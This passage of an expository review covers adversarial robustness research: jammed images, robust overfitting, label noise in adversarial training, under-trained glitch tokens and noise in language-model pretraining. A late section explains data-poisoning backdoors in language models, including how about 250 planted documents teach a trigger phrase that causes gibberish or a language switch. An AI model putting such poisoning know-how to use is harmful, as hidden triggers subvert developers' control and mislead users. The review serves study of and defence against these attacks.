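If fragile patterns are only correlated with the class, they should sometimes favour the wrong answer even without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network alone was right on 5,002 images, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 2,140, which the paper calls "jammed".

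When the researchers filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly. They then added the fine detail of jammed images to other images, which both networks had classified correctly. Only 0.17% of the combinations got the jammed image's wrong label, barely more than the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The misleading detail works only in its original image, unlike an agency's tag, which works on any picture it is pasted onto, as the sports car that became a "horse" showed.

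Which images were jammed depended heavily on the network. Typically, less than 15% of the images jammed for either of two different architectures were jammed for both. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the jammed set and added 873 new ones. The researchers see this as evidence that the weakness lies in the combination of model and data, not in particular images.

The way the images were selected could produce much of this without any misleading pattern. The jammed images are ones the ordinary network got wrong, so its accuracy on them starts at zero and any change can only raise it. Many may be borderline cases, where a slight crop is enough to change the network's answer. Two ordinary networks with different random starting points would also disagree on some images, but the paper gives no figures for such a pair. If their disagreements were as numerous and as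 easy to reverse, there would be little reason to attribute the jammed images to non-robust features.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The three possible origins lead to different predictions.

| Origin of the weakness | New recording equipment | New dataset of the same objects | Other networks and training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objects | The pattern still predicts the class if the equipment records enough detail | Networks trained on it learn the same pattern, and perturbations transfer | Any method that responds to faint detail can learn the pattern |
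| The dataset | The pattern stops predicting the class | Networks trained on it don't learn the pattern, and perturbations transfer poorly | Networks trained on the old dataset share the weakness |
| One trained network | No change, as there is no pattern in the images to lose | Perturbations don't transfer | Retraining from a new random start moves the weak spots |

Most of these studies measure transfer between networks trained on the same images, which separates the last row from the other two. To separate objects from datasets, researchers need images from two sources that share no equipment or processing. They could make a next-class training set from source A, train a network on it, and test it on unmodified images from source B. They would also need a control trained on A's original images, because a change of source lowers accuracy anyway. Suppose the control scores 95% on A and 85%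 on B, and the network trained on perturbed images scores 44% on A. If that network scores about 40% on B, the patterns mostly belong to the objects, but if it scores 10%, no better than guessing, they probably belong to the dataset.

Ilyas and colleagues came closest to testing this with CIFAR-10.1, on which their next-class network did as well as on the ordinary test set. This result is evidence that the patterns the network learned aren't confined to one collection of photographs. It is weaker evidence that they aren't traces of processing that both collections went through, such as shrinking every picture to 32 by 32 pixels.

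A fall to chance on source B would still be ambiguous if B's cameras recorded less detail. Pathologists could avoid this by scanning the same tissue slides on two scanners of equal resolution. Because the tissue is identical, a pattern that predicts the diagnosis on only one scanner must come from the scanner. This test would miss patterns caused by staining, because the laboratory stains the tissue before scanning. To check for these patterns, researchers could have neighbouring slices of one tissue sample stained in different laboratories.

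## Whether a model can ignore noise and still learn rare cases

Ideally, a network would ignore the horse mislabelled "donkey" and still learn the horse in mid-jump. Ordinary training memorises both. A method that prevents memorisation tends to lose both, because the rest of the data gives little support to either label. According to Feldman's long-tail argument, a network that fails to learn the jumping horse will also be less accurate on other jumping horses. Ignoring the mislabelled horse does no harm and may make the network more robust.

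### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

To fit an example in adversarial training, a model must give the example's recorded label to every image within the perturbation budget. This makes a wrong label harder to memorise, because a narrow exception around one image is no longer enough.

Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network with a budget of 0.3 failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels.

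The network therefore rejected almost nothing except randomised labels, and few of those. Of MNIST's 60,000 training labels, 9,000 (15%) were randomised. About one in ten of these would be right by chance, so about 8,100 were wrong. The network fitted roughly seven out of eight of the wrong labels. It could probably have fitted the rest, because two different digits usually have at least one pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so regions of radius 0.3 around them don't overlap.

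On CIFAR-10, adversarial training left out many more correctly labelled images. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks on unperturbed images.

| Training budget (Euclidean norm) | Test images | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

At a budget of 0.25, the network missed about 1,400 of the 50,000 training images. CIFAR-10 probably has only 270 to 400 wrong training labels, so at least 1,000 of the missed images had the right label. At a budget of 1.0, the network missed about 7,000.

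Many of the missed images seem to be rare cases, since they had higher memorisation scores than other images of their class. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs of very similar training and test images that an ordinary network got right and an adversarially trained one got wrong. They picked these pairs by hand, so the pairs illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

An artificial task shows the same effect without any wrong labels. The data lay in circles of different sizes, and all points in a circle had the same label. Ordinary networks classified every circle correctly but left little margin around many of them. Adversarially trained networks left wide margins around the large circles but misclassified the small ones.

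Rare cases may explain only part of the fall in test accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a network also loses accuracy when it stops using fragile patterns. This loss would affect both training and test images.

### Robust overfitting

A network that does not fit difficult examples early in adversarial training may still fit them later. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial error on new images falls at first and then rises, while error on the training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, they first reduced the size of the training steps at the 100th pass through the data, and adversarial error on new images was lowest soon after.

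| Dataset | Budget (maximum norm) | Lowest adversarial error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Reducing the step size more gradually did not prevent error from rising late in training. Wider networks were more robust overall, but their error also rose.

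Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose when to stop training a ResNet-18, and got an adversarial error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the network's best point in training. With early stopping, standard adversarial training also matched the published error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 for TRADES, a newer variant that balances ordinary and adversarial accuracy. When the researchers ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

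Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes robust overfitting, ordinary overfitting and a sudden failure of single-step adversarial training to networks memorising particular training patterns too strongly. This does not explain why memorising does much more harm in adversarial training than in ordinary training, where it is often benign.

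### Label noise that the perturbations create

One possible reason is that adversarial training creates its own label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) point out in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that a perturbed image keeps its original label. Suppose the correct label for a horse photograph is "horse" with 100% probability, and the attack changes the correct probabilities to 90% "horse" and 10% "donkey". If labels for 100 such images were drawn from the new probabilities, about ten would be "donkey", but the training set labels all 100 "horse". Dong and colleagues count this as 10% label noise. The attack changes every training image, so even a slight shift in the probabilities adds up to a lot of noise.

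They also prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels *p*<sub>e</sub> when the attack is a single gradient step against an ideal classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p_e\ \geq\ \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\left[\frac{2(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{L}-\varepsilon\,\sigma_M\right]-\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

Here ε is the budget, *N* is the number of training examples, and *q* is the average probability that an unperturbed image's recorded label is right. *L* limits how fast the true probability of that label can change, and σ<sub>*m*</sub> and σ<sub>*M*</sub> are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability near the image. For small budgets, the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the original images. If every original label is certain, *q* is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Nobody knows the curvatures for photographs, so we can't use the theorem to calculate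 how much noise a real training set contains.

This noise differs from a flipped label because "horse" is still the best single label for all 100 images in the example, and the labels don't contradict one another. A problem arises when the attack makes a horse look partly like a donkey and a donkey look partly like a horse. The network then has to give two similar, ambiguous images different labels with full certainty, which it can only do by memorising their individual details.

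The true label may also not change at all, since people still see a horse after a perturbation of 8/255. The account makes more sense if fragile patterns are real evidence about the class, as Ilyas and colleagues hold. Reversing such a pattern would then make the label less certain, even if nobody can see the difference.

Dong and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They perturbed the images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the test error rose late in training. It did not rise with unperturbed images, or with Gaussian noise at the much larger radius of 80/255. The noise control shows that overfitting depends on the direction of the perturbation, not just on its presence.

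In adversarial training, overfitting was worse with larger budgets and milder when the researchers kept only the training images that a group of other networks classified most confidently. Both results fit the theorem, although confidently classified images also contain fewer rare cases.

Dong and colleagues regard robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent, because when they trained a fairly large network for far longer than usual, its adversarial error fell again after 1,000 passes. In a medium-sized network, the error fell and then rose, but did not fall again. Rice and colleagues had concluded that robust overfitting and double descent are separate, because widening a network and training it for longer had different effects.

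### Hard examples in adversarial training

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace robust overfitting to hard training images. They rated the difficulty of each CIFAR-10 training image by how often networks misclassified it during training. In adversarial training, the network began to fit the hardest 10,000 images when the step size fell at the 100th pass through the data. Adversarial accuracy on test images started to drop then too, while training accuracy on the easiest 10,000 images barely changed.

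They then removed images and trained again. Adversarial accuracy here is the share of test images that a network still gets right under attack.

| Training set | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

The hardest images raised ordinary accuracy by about 2.5 points and lowered adversarial accuracy by about 1.6. If they had been mostly mislabelled, removing them should not have lowered ordinary accuracy so much.

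Another experiment gives stronger evidence for this. An ordinary network trained only on the 10,000 hardest images scored 77.60% on the test set, almost as much as one trained on the 10,000 easiest (78.46%). It could not have learned so much from a set full of wrong labels. With adversarial training, the easy set gave 61.63% ordinary accuracy and 39.56% adversarial accuracy, while the hard set gave 19.92% and 8.68%. Random guessing would give 10%.

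Lee and colleagues conclude that hard images contain fragile patterns and individual details but no cues that survive an attack. Their theory assumes this, so their theorem that more hard examples reduce robustness largely follows from the assumption. Their experiments provide better support. A network whose training set included the 5,000 hardest images classified nearly all of them correctly under attack, while one trained without them got almost none right. This contrast is partly due to how the researchers chose the images, since they counted an image as hard if networks tended to get it wrong.

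Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarial training leaves noisy and rare examples unfitted, and that this partly explains its robustness. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, adversarially trained networks memorise the hard examples if training runs for long enough, and lose robustness as a result. The two findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the adversarially trained MNIST network had also fitted most of its wrong labels. How much a network leaves unfitted seems to depend on its size, the budget and when training stops.

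### When fitting everything does no harm

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions in which a network can fit its whole training set under attack and still be robust on new images. In the paper's model, each image consists of several patches. One contains a signal shared by every image of a class, and the others contain random noise. A simplified vision transformer has to learn which patch contains the signal.

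Let *N* be the number of training images and SNR the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise in a patch. If the budget is small enough, benign overfitting occurs when *N* × SNR² is above some constant. Four times as many images can therefore make up for a signal half as strong. For a budget τ, a signal of length ‖μ‖ and *d* values per patch, the adversarial error is then at most

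$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\Big)^2\Big),$$

where *C* is a constant. A budget of 5% of the signal's length reduces the exponent by about a tenth, and a budget of 50% reduces it by three quarters. With moderately large budgets, the transformer no longer learns to concentrate on the signal patch. It behaves like a linear model and needs a stronger signal or more data. Once the budget reaches the full length of the signal, every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 25%.

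Zhang and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary on artificial data, using 2 to 22 training images and a budget of 5% of the signal's length. They found a similar pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise.

Fitting every example under attack therefore doesn't necessarily cause robust overfitting. But the model has neither the wrong labels nor the rare cases that conflict in real data. No horse is a rare case, because every horse has the same signal at full strength. If the budget is well below the length of the signal, the perturbed images also keep a clear label, so the kind of noise Dong and colleagues describe hardly arises. The result is about noise in the inputs, so it doesn't contradict Hao and Zhang's finding that fitting noisy targets destroys robustness.

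### What each remedy discards

The table compares remedies on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm. The studies used different networks and attacks, so only rows from the same study are comparable. Each cell gives the accuracy without the remedy and then with it.

| Remedy | What it discards | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Whatever the network would learn late | 84.91% → 82.67% | 41.42% → 47.35% | Dong and colleagues |
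| Labels softened by a trained network | Certainty about ambiguous images | 84.91% → 84.47% | 41.42% → 48.80% | Dong and colleagues |
| Removing the hardest 10% | Rare cases and wrong labels | 87.19% → 86.44% | 51.80% → 52.56% | Lee and colleagues |
| Softening all labels equally | Some certainty about every image | 87.19% → 86.96% | 51.80% → 51.99% | Lee and colleagues |
| Softening labels by difficulty | Certainty about hard images | 87.19% → 87.13% | 51.80% → 54.03% | Lee and colleagues |
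| 500,000 extra images, plus early stopping | Whatever the network would learn late | – | 53.3% → 59.8% | Rice and colleagues |

Early stopping is the clearest example of this conflict. In Dong and colleagues' baseline, the late part of training raised ordinary accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered adversarial accuracy by 5.9 points. A developer who stops early avoids this drop, but the network also misses any useful rare cases it would have learned in that time.

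Softened labels mostly avoid this problem. Dong and colleagues first train one network adversarially, then use its probabilities to label the perturbed images for a second network. They soften the probabilities further and mix them with the original label, using held-out data to choose the amount of softening and the mixing proportions. For CIFAR-10, the mixture was 80% softened probabilities and 20% original label. If the softened probabilities for a perturbed horse are 70% "horse" and 30% "donkey", the new label is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 76% "horse" and 24% "donkey".

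Adversarial accuracy then fell by only 0.25 points late in training, instead of 5.93. Early stopping alone would have provided most of the gain in the table. But the second network at its best still beat the early-stopped baseline, scoring 84.26% versus 82.67% on ordinary images and 49.05% versus 47.35% under attack. This is good evidence that part of the conflict comes from how developers set the labels.

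Removing outliers is cruder, because the hardest images include both useful rare cases and wrong labels. It is also hard to know how many to remove. Lee and colleagues improved adversarial accuracy by removing up to about 20% of the training set, but accuracy fell again when they removed more. The best cut-off changed with the budget.

They therefore keep the hard images but train on them less forcefully by softening their labels. The easiest image keeps a label of 100%, the hardest gets a lower value chosen by the developer, and the others fall in between by difficulty. If the lowest value is 70%, an image halfway up the scale gets 85%. Softening all labels equally, with the same average strength, had almost no effect on adversarial accuracy, so the gain depends on softening the labels of hard images more. On SVHN, softening by difficulty raised adversarial accuracy from 35.20% to 42.01%.

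But this method does not separate noise from rare cases. If the jumping horse and the mislabelled horse have the same difficulty score, they get equally soft labels. The network can still learn something from the jumping horse, but it also learns something from the wrong label.

More data can help with both problems. More images of jumping horses make the first one less rare, and more images of side-on horses outweigh the wrong label. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Some of those labels were presumably wrong, but adding the images was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping. With these images, results still varied widely from one pass to the next late in training, and without early stopping the average adversarial accuracy was only 52.9%. At the end of training, penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the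 training images did no better than early stopping alone.

Relabelling would discard nothing useful, but it may not help much on CIFAR-10. When Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, ordinary accuracy fell but adversarial accuracy hardly changed. If thousands of new errors on these images barely affect adversarial accuracy, correcting the few hundred original errors is unlikely to improve it much, assuming most of those are also on hard images. Relabelling could matter more on a dataset like ImageNet, where far more labels are wrong.

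Combining remedies gives higher scores. In Lee and colleagues' 2026 tests, difficulty-based softening combined with averaging the network's weights over the course of training reached 55.91% adversarial accuracy and 87.14% ordinary accuracy. Adding the softening to a method that uses extra unlabelled images raised adversarial accuracy from 57.26% to 57.81%. This small gain suggests that the remedies partly overlap. These figures compare methods on one network design and are not records for CIFAR-10.

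### What would show that the conflict is avoidable

To test whether a model can ignore noise and still learn rare cases, researchers would need a training set in which they know which images are rare and which are mislabelled, like the one D'souza and colleagues built. Measuring overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, because a gain on common images can hide a loss on rare ones. Researchers could train one network adversarially on this set and another on the same images with every label corrected. The first network would have ignored the noise and still learned the rare cases if it gave the mislabelled images their true labels and did as well as the second on new images of the rare kinds, with and without an attack.

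The number of examples of each rare kind should vary, say from one to 100. With a single example, success would require information beyond the inputs and labels, such as a second person's label or a finer set of classes.

Some evidence suggests that finer classes help. Sanyal and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then added up its scores within each of the dataset's broader groups. This network had lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget than one trained directly on the broad groups. However, the 100 classes are equally common, so the experiment did not test rare cases.

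Varying the number of examples would also test Lee and colleagues' explanation. If adversarial training learned a rare kind of image once it had 10 or 20 examples, the problem would have been too little data. If it still failed with 100, while ordinary training succeeded, the rare kind would probably have no cues strong enough to survive the attack. Cleaner labels would not fix that, so the developer would have to accept a smaller attack budget or lower accuracy on that kind of image.

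## Whether the same mechanisms operate in language models

Nearly all the evidence on adversarial examples so far comes from image classifiers. A language model is also a classifier, in the sense that it predicts which token comes next in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and they serve as the classes. Training uses the same logarithmic loss, with the token that actually came next as the label.

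Even clean text doesn't have a single right label, or next word, at each point. After "The horse jumped over the", both "fence" and "gate" are reasonable. A model can only bring its loss to zero by memorising which word followed in each document. Errors caused by altered text are also harder to identify, since a question may have many acceptable answers.

### Tokens and small changes to text

A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and joining the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, many thousands of times over. The network receives each token as a list of adjustable numbers called an embedding, and every token in the vocabulary has its own.

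An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't change a word by 1%. A gradient still shows which way to move a token's embedding to raise the loss, but most points in that direction don't correspond to any token. The attacker therefore has to substitute a different token, and the gradient may predict the effect of such a large change badly. So Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that thousands of tiny changes add up doesn't apply directly to a sentence of 20 tokens.

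The perturbation budget is also harder to define for text. Limiting the number of changed letters may not preserve the meaning of a sentence, since changing "now" to "not" can reverse it. A change that looks trivial to a person can also give the model quite different tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model that correctly linked "fort awesome" to a library of icons, but described a fort-building game when the space was missing. Removing the space turns the name from a series of ordinary tokens into a single token that the model handles badly.

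The tokens can change even when the text stays the same. When Tang and colleagues deleted one tokeniser's rule for forming the token "rastructure", the word "Infrastructure" reached the model as three tokens instead of one. The model had passed a simple test on the word before the change but failed it afterwards.

### Strings that hardly occur in training

Developers usually build the tokeniser before training the model, often from a smaller or different collection of text. A string that is common in that collection can be almost absent from the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, call the resulting vocabulary entries under-trained tokens, also known as glitch tokens. In the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, many are usernames or parts of usernames. For StarCoder2, a model for writing code, Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one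 document that repeated a run of dummy Latin text. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of longer tokens, even if those pieces almost never occur on their own.

Models that share a tokeniser but were trained on different text provide a rough test of this explanation. Land and Bartolo checked the 2% of tokens in each vocabulary that they most suspected of being under-trained.

| Model | Tokeniser | Tokens tested | Confirmed under-trained |
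|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from its own training text | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |

In both pairs, the model with the borrowed tokeniser has far more under-trained tokens. The models also differ in size and training method, so the mismatch in text may not explain the whole difference.

Training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the embedding stays near its random starting value, or shrinks if the developers use weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. If each step multiplied an unused embedding by 0.9999, it would have less than 0.005% of its original length after 100,000 steps, and the later layers would receive almost no information about which string the token represents.

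In the output layer, every training step lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next. If a token never comes next in the training data, its score is only ever lowered, so the model can hardly produce it. When a user asks the model to repeat the token, the model may make up another word or start repeating itself.

An image network usually ends up memorising an unusual photograph, such as one of a horse in mid-jump, using weights trained on all its photographs. In a language model, a rare token has its own parameters, which examples of other tokens do little to train, so the resulting errors come from too little learning rather than from memorisation.

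### How researchers find under-trained tokens

Land and Bartolo use the traces that this neglect leaves in the parameters. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, they look for unusually short input embeddings. If it uses the same embeddings for both, they rely on the fact that unused tokens all get pushed in a similar direction. They average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, call the average *u*, and calculate for each token's embedding *e*<sub>*i*</sub>

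$$1-\frac{e_i\cdot u}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

This is zero if the embedding points in exactly the same direction as *u*. They then give the model repetitive prompts that would make it very likely to produce an ordinary token. They count a suspicious token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

For OLMo, whose training data are public, the measures closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. When Land and Bartolo checked every token, more than 90% of those that failed were among the most suspicious 2%. Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. The true share of troublesome tokens may be higher, because the 1% threshold is strict and some tokens that pass the check still cause errors.

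Later methods look for other signs of glitch tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchHunter, which looks for dense clusters of similar embeddings. Its developers based it on a study of 182,517 tokens in seven models. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises two more methods. GlitchProber detects unusual activity in the middle layers, and GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.

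GlitchMiner comes closest to linking rare training data with adversarial search, because it shows that gradients can help find tokens that the model was rarely trained on. But it searches for any token that confuses the model, not for a small change to an input that the model handles correctly.

Tang and colleagues cite user reports that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 still have glitch tokens. They also asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters in every token of their vocabularies, and each model failed at least one task on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its tokens. These figures aren't comparable with Land and Bartolo's, since a model may miscount the characters in a token it has seen millions of times. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 tokens and Llama-3.1-70B on 15,878, although both use the same vocabulary, so failure depends on the model as well as the token.

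Tang and colleagues then replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same string, without changing the model. When they searched for the best replacement, an average of 85% of the faulty tokens passed all three tasks. Part of this success comes from choosing among many candidates, but splitting each token into the pieces it was built from still recovered 38% to 44% of the faulty tokens in the three models they tested. For those tokens, the fault lay in the vocabulary entry, since the model could handle the same string in pieces.

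### Random noise in training text

Text from the web contains garbled characters, and a few studies have added such noise on purpose. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on web text with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by only about 0.2% with 5% noise and about 1% with 20%. The loss on the noise itself fell very slowly, which means the model was hardly memorising it.

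The model could not have memorised all of the random tokens. At 5%, the training set contained about 400 million of them. Each carries about 15 bits, so together they carry about 6 billion bits. The model's 124 million parameters can hold only about 4 billion bits, even at 32 bits each. The theorems about memorised wrong labels assume an exact fit, so they don't apply to this model.

Ru and colleagues attribute the small effect to the lack of overlap between random and real text. If the preceding tokens are gibberish, the model can predict more gibberish without changing what it predicts after an English sentence. Noise also did little harm when they used the models' outputs to classify texts, for instance by sentiment. Average accuracy with a linear classifier was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. It fell to 69.8% when the noise came from a narrow range of the vocabulary, but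 this loss disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* that these tests covered too narrow a kind of noise. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting with 20 random starting points. Every run without noise was stable, but some runs with noise diverged, meaning the loss rose and stayed high.

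The worst noise consisted of only five different tokens, inserted at random places in documents. A model with 540 million parameters never diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and always did at 70%. Deeper models were more sensitive, and one with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. Whether the five tokens were common or rare in ordinary text made almost no difference, so this is a different problem from that of under-trained tokens.

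The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues put the noise inside sentences, so the model could not treat gibberish and real text as separate. They also prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, by normalising the vectors that the attention layers compare when relating each token to earlier ones. Training on noisy text can therefore be stable, although cleaning the data still gave the lowest loss.

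Neither study measured adversarial error. Sanyal and colleagues showed that flipped labels make image classifiers easier to attack, but the claim that random text does the same to language models so far rests only on analogy. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) tries to protect models by training them on artificial sequences first, but it also mainly measures loss on clean text rather than adversarial error.

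Errors in text can also follow a rule, and then they resemble artefacts more than noise. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) compares random errors with rule-based ones, using 5,000 mathematical problems that each appear once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the rule-based version, a single false rule produces all the errors for a given type of problem. If the random errors lead to ten equally likely wrong answers, the best prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. With the false rule, the only wrong answer also gets 50%, so the data no longer favour the correct answer.

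### A trigger phrase learned from 250 documents

The clearest parallel to the agency's tag on the horse photographs comes from text planted on purpose in training data. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tried to teach language models to answer a trigger phrase with gibberish and otherwise behave normally (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Each planted document began like an ordinary one, then contained the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

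The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text and trained each version from three random starting points. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, for 72 models in all.

Souly and colleagues tested each model by having it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as an even choice among 50 tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The 250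 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so little in them opposes the link between the trigger and gibberish, just as no donkey photograph weakened the link between the tag and "horse". This may be why more clean text doesn't dilute the effect. Larger models may also learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution. The extra runs help to separate these explanations. For the two smaller sizes, the amount of clean text varied fourfold while the model stayed the same size, and the attack worked about equally well.

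In a second set of experiments, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the response. The model mostly ignored similar-looking phrases, so it had learned something close to the exact trigger phrase.

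Both behaviours are simple, and the largest model is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the triggers survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a small simulation of this, they trained the German-switching model to answer German questions in English. This reduced the response to the trigger almost to zero, but the training examples directly targeted the unwanted behaviour.

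*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows planted triggers for more complex actions through post-training. It adds a control by putting models without planted documents through the same stages. These models never performed the planted action, at any size or stage, which indicates that the planted documents caused it in the other models. After post-training, the models with planted documents performed the action in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger.

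### Planted cues and adversarial search

A trigger phrase is a learned shortcut, like the patterns in unlearnable examples. It differs from an adversarial example because the attacker chooses it before training and needs access to the training data, rather than searching a finished model for existing weaknesses. The phrase also doesn't have to be a small or hidden change to the input.

The trigger experiments show that a language model can learn a general rule from a few hundred documents that share a cue, but not that weaknesses found by search come from similar cues that entered the data by accident. To establish this link, researchers would have to find the documents responsible for such a weakness and retrain the model without them.

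The explanations that don't depend on faulty data are, in principle, easier to apply to language models. Superposition could cause interference in a language model too, but the superposition experiments described earlier used toy models and image networks. How readily an attacker could exploit the interference would depend on which combinations of features real tokens can produce.

Many language models now accept images as well as text. An attacker can use gradients to make small changes to thousands of pixels, just as with an image classifier, so the findings from image classifiers apply more directly to image inputs than to text.
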